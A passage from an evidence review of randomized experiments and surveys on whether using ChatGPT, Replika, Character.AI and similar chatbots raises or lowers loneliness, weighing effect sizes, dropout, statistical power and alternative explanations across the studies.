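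Loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (β = -0.10, p = 0.03). The difference is a tenth of the spread of starting scores, which in Fang's trial would be about 0.08 points on the loneliness scale. That is small, but more than twice the difference associated with one standard deviation of daily use in the March version.

The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10). The average difference in time spent socializing was not significant (p = 0.08), although the gap between the groups widened significantly over time. The abstract's statement that the fourteen-day group spent more time socializing is therefore only partly right.

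Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Most (84.4%) used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Giving up a chatbot companion therefore can't explain much of the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI displaces small exchanges with people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may phone a relative, and the two may go on to talk about other things.

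Participants' accounts give this idea some support. In the fourteen-day group, 7.7% of written answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI for help or company, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Another 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. A small average effect could come from a minority whose habits changed a lot.

The break did not help heavier daily users more than lighter ones (β = 0.002, p = 0.97), though it did help people with older ChatGPT accounts more (β = -0.11). The daily-use result is some evidence against the simplest causal reading of Fang's result. If every extra minute made people lonelier, those who gave up the most minutes should have benefited most. But the margin of error on the daily-use estimate is about 0.09 either way, nearly as large as the effect of the break, and participants estimated their own daily use. The experiment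 could easily have missed a moderate difference between heavier and lighter users.

### Could expectations explain the result?

Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, so anyone who believes that time away from technology is good for them may report feeling less lonely after two weeks, whether or not they are. The one-day break was meant to reduce this problem by giving both groups some experience of quitting, but it can't have done so completely, because people in the one-day group knew their break lasted only a day.

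However, the fourteen-day group did not report significantly better mood or general well-being, and people who expected the break to help would presumably have expected to feel happier too. They also reported meeting more people, which is harder to attribute to wishful thinking than a change in feelings, although both were self-reported.

In the fourteen-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, probably because the bonus for complying was $80 for the long break and $5.71 for the short one. This uneven dropout would make the break look better than it was if contented people were the most likely to leave the one-day group, and worse if lonely people were. Zhao and colleagues report similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for dropout. About 81% of those who finished the fourteen-day condition complied fully, and lapses by the rest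 would tend to shrink the measured effect.

Loneliness was still lower two weeks after people could use AI again (β = -0.16, p = 0.02). The results don't establish that the benefit grew, because the two estimates are well within each other's margins of error and only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up. It is unclear why the effect lasted. The fourteen-day group said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps some people kept up the contacts they had made during the break.

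With a p value of 0.03, the main result needs replication. It also may not apply to the people who depend on chatbots most, because the study included only people willing to stop using them for $40 a week.

### Adding personal conversations

A much larger experiment had the opposite result. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, the same length as Fang's trial, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. People who had them also ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample as 12,365 and reports that those assigned to the conversations found them pleasant but spent less time in person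 with friends and family.

This study comes closer than the others to supplying the comparison group that Fang's trial lacked. Expectations are also a less obvious explanation here than in the break experiment, since people asked to confide in a chatbot every day might well expect it to comfort them.

But the control group had no daily task. Dwelling on personal matters for a month might make people feel worse even if they wrote in a diary, and Fréget suggested to Fortune that AI conversations may "prolong rumination". The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to count the days they had one, as planned in the study's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). Adding a group that wrote about the same topics without AI would show how much of the harm comes from the chatbot.

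### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a University of British Columbia study in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting Sam, a chatbot designed to act as a caring friend, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or keeping a brief journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

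Chatting with Sam had the same effect on loneliness as writing one sentence a day in a journal. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* notes that students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. The researchers caution that the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

Li thinks the chatbot's weakness may be that users can't give anything back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return support when texting a person. A simpler possibility is that meeting a fellow student in the first term at university, someone they might have lunch with, reduces loneliness however good the texting is.

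### A companion chatbot or word games

Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika, a chatbot made for companionship. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with it or play online word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and analysed the 155 who finished. Loneliness did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did social health, a broader measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. Replika users reported more desire for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by the end of the trial.

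The paper is better known for its mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. People who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like (a coefficient of 0.54), and those who saw it as more human-like tended to report that it had affected their social lives more (0.30). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of 0.16, a little over half of the total link of 0.29 between wanting contact and reporting an effect.

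This result is not evidence of harm, because the analysis ignored whether participants rated the effect on their social lives as harmful or helpful. It used only each rating's distance from 4, the neutral point on a seven-point scale, so a 2 and a 6 counted the same. When Guingrich and Graziano took direction into account, people who saw Replika as more human-like reported more helpful effects. They did not score significantly higher or lower on the separate social health scale.

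The word games give another reason for caution, because players who attributed more mind to the games also reported larger social effects. The coefficient was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Seeing a word game as a person is unlikely to change someone's friendships. Some participants may instead give higher ratings on every questionnaire, as with trust in Fang's trial. People who wanted company were more inclined to see Replika as human-like, and this was the only part of the pattern specific to it.

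### Following people for a year

None of these experiments lasted longer than a month. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months, so they could check whether loneliness rose before or after the use of chatbots for advice, conversation or company increased.

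When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, they found a link in both directions. More isolated people tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and people who used them more tended to be more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection.

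Dunn, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, attributes the difference to stability. A person's general sense of connection changes slowly, so a little more chatbot use is unlikely to shift it, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. That is plausible, but feelings of isolation would then also respond more to everything else in a person's life, including things that might lead them to use a chatbot. The evidence that loneliness affects chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, since that effect appeared with both measures.

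The study weakens one alternative explanation of Fang's result, that some upheaval during the month made people both lonelier and more eager to talk to a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers asked about moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. That list did not include job loss or illness. Breakups tended to precede lower social connection, but not greater chatbot use.

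Of the 2,149 participants, only 979 answered all four surveys, and no more than 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

### Surveys of heavy and companion users

Surveys taken at one time reach people who use chatbots far more than Fang's participants did, or for different purposes. As part of the same project as Fang's trial, Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed users. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that, across the two studies, most people treated ChatGPT like any other software tool, and the signs of trouble were concentrated in the top 10% of users by time spent. This makes it less likely that the association in the trial arose only because the researchers paid people to chat daily, but it doesn't show whether those heavy users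 were already struggling.

Why people use chatbots may matter more than how much time they spend on them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. More intensive users had higher well-being overall, but those who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being (β = -0.48). This gap was wider among those who used the service intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with fewer close contacts were also more likely to name companionship, as one would expect if loneliness leads people to chatbots.

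It is hard to determine why people use chatbots. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't establish this, because people who are already unhappy may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

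### Why the experiments disagree

Two of the four experiments suggest that AI use makes people lonelier, and two found no significant effect of a chatbot on loneliness. Differences in sample size may explain much of this disagreement. The table shows roughly the smallest difference in loneliness, in standard deviations, that each experiment had a good chance of detecting. The figure for Fréget and colleagues comes from their registration, and the others are estimates from standard errors or group sizes.

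| Experiment | Change in use | Compared with | Detectable difference | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Added personal conversations | Usual life | 0.06 | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | Removed AI for 14 days | One day without AI | 0.13 | Fell |
| Li | Added a supportive chatbot | Brief journal | 0.4 | No clear difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Added Replika | Word games | 0.45 | No clear difference |

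Adjusting for starting scores would make the two smaller experiments somewhat more sensitive, but they would probably still miss an effect of 0.1. Their results are compatible with a small harm or a small benefit, but they make it unlikely that a few weeks with a chatbot has a large effect on the average person's loneliness.

Results may also depend on when researchers ask about loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to a person, and that a week of daily conversations gave similar results. A chatbot can lift someone's spirits for an evening without changing how lonely they feel over a month. It could even do both good and harm if the pleasant evening replaces a phone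 call to a friend.

The experiments also changed different kinds of use. Fréget and colleagues added personal talk, while Zhao and colleagues mostly removed practical help, so the two results support each other only loosely. Confiding in a chatbot might make people brood, and relying on one for recipes might deprive them of small talk with other people. Stopping is also not simply the reverse of starting, because a regular user who loses ChatGPT has to find other help at once, which may bring more human contact than they would have had if they had never used it.

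A chatbot's manner might matter too, as Fang's team expected when they compared voices. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user over 20 daily sessions (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Zhao and colleagues cite that experiment among those that found limited evidence of changes in psychological well-being.

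Very isolated people could respond differently from the people in all these samples, because they have less human contact to lose. Dunn suggests that AI companions might be valuable to isolated elderly people. The evidence so far can't settle this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomized trials with a total of 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness, but the plausible range ran from an enormous benefit to a very large harm.
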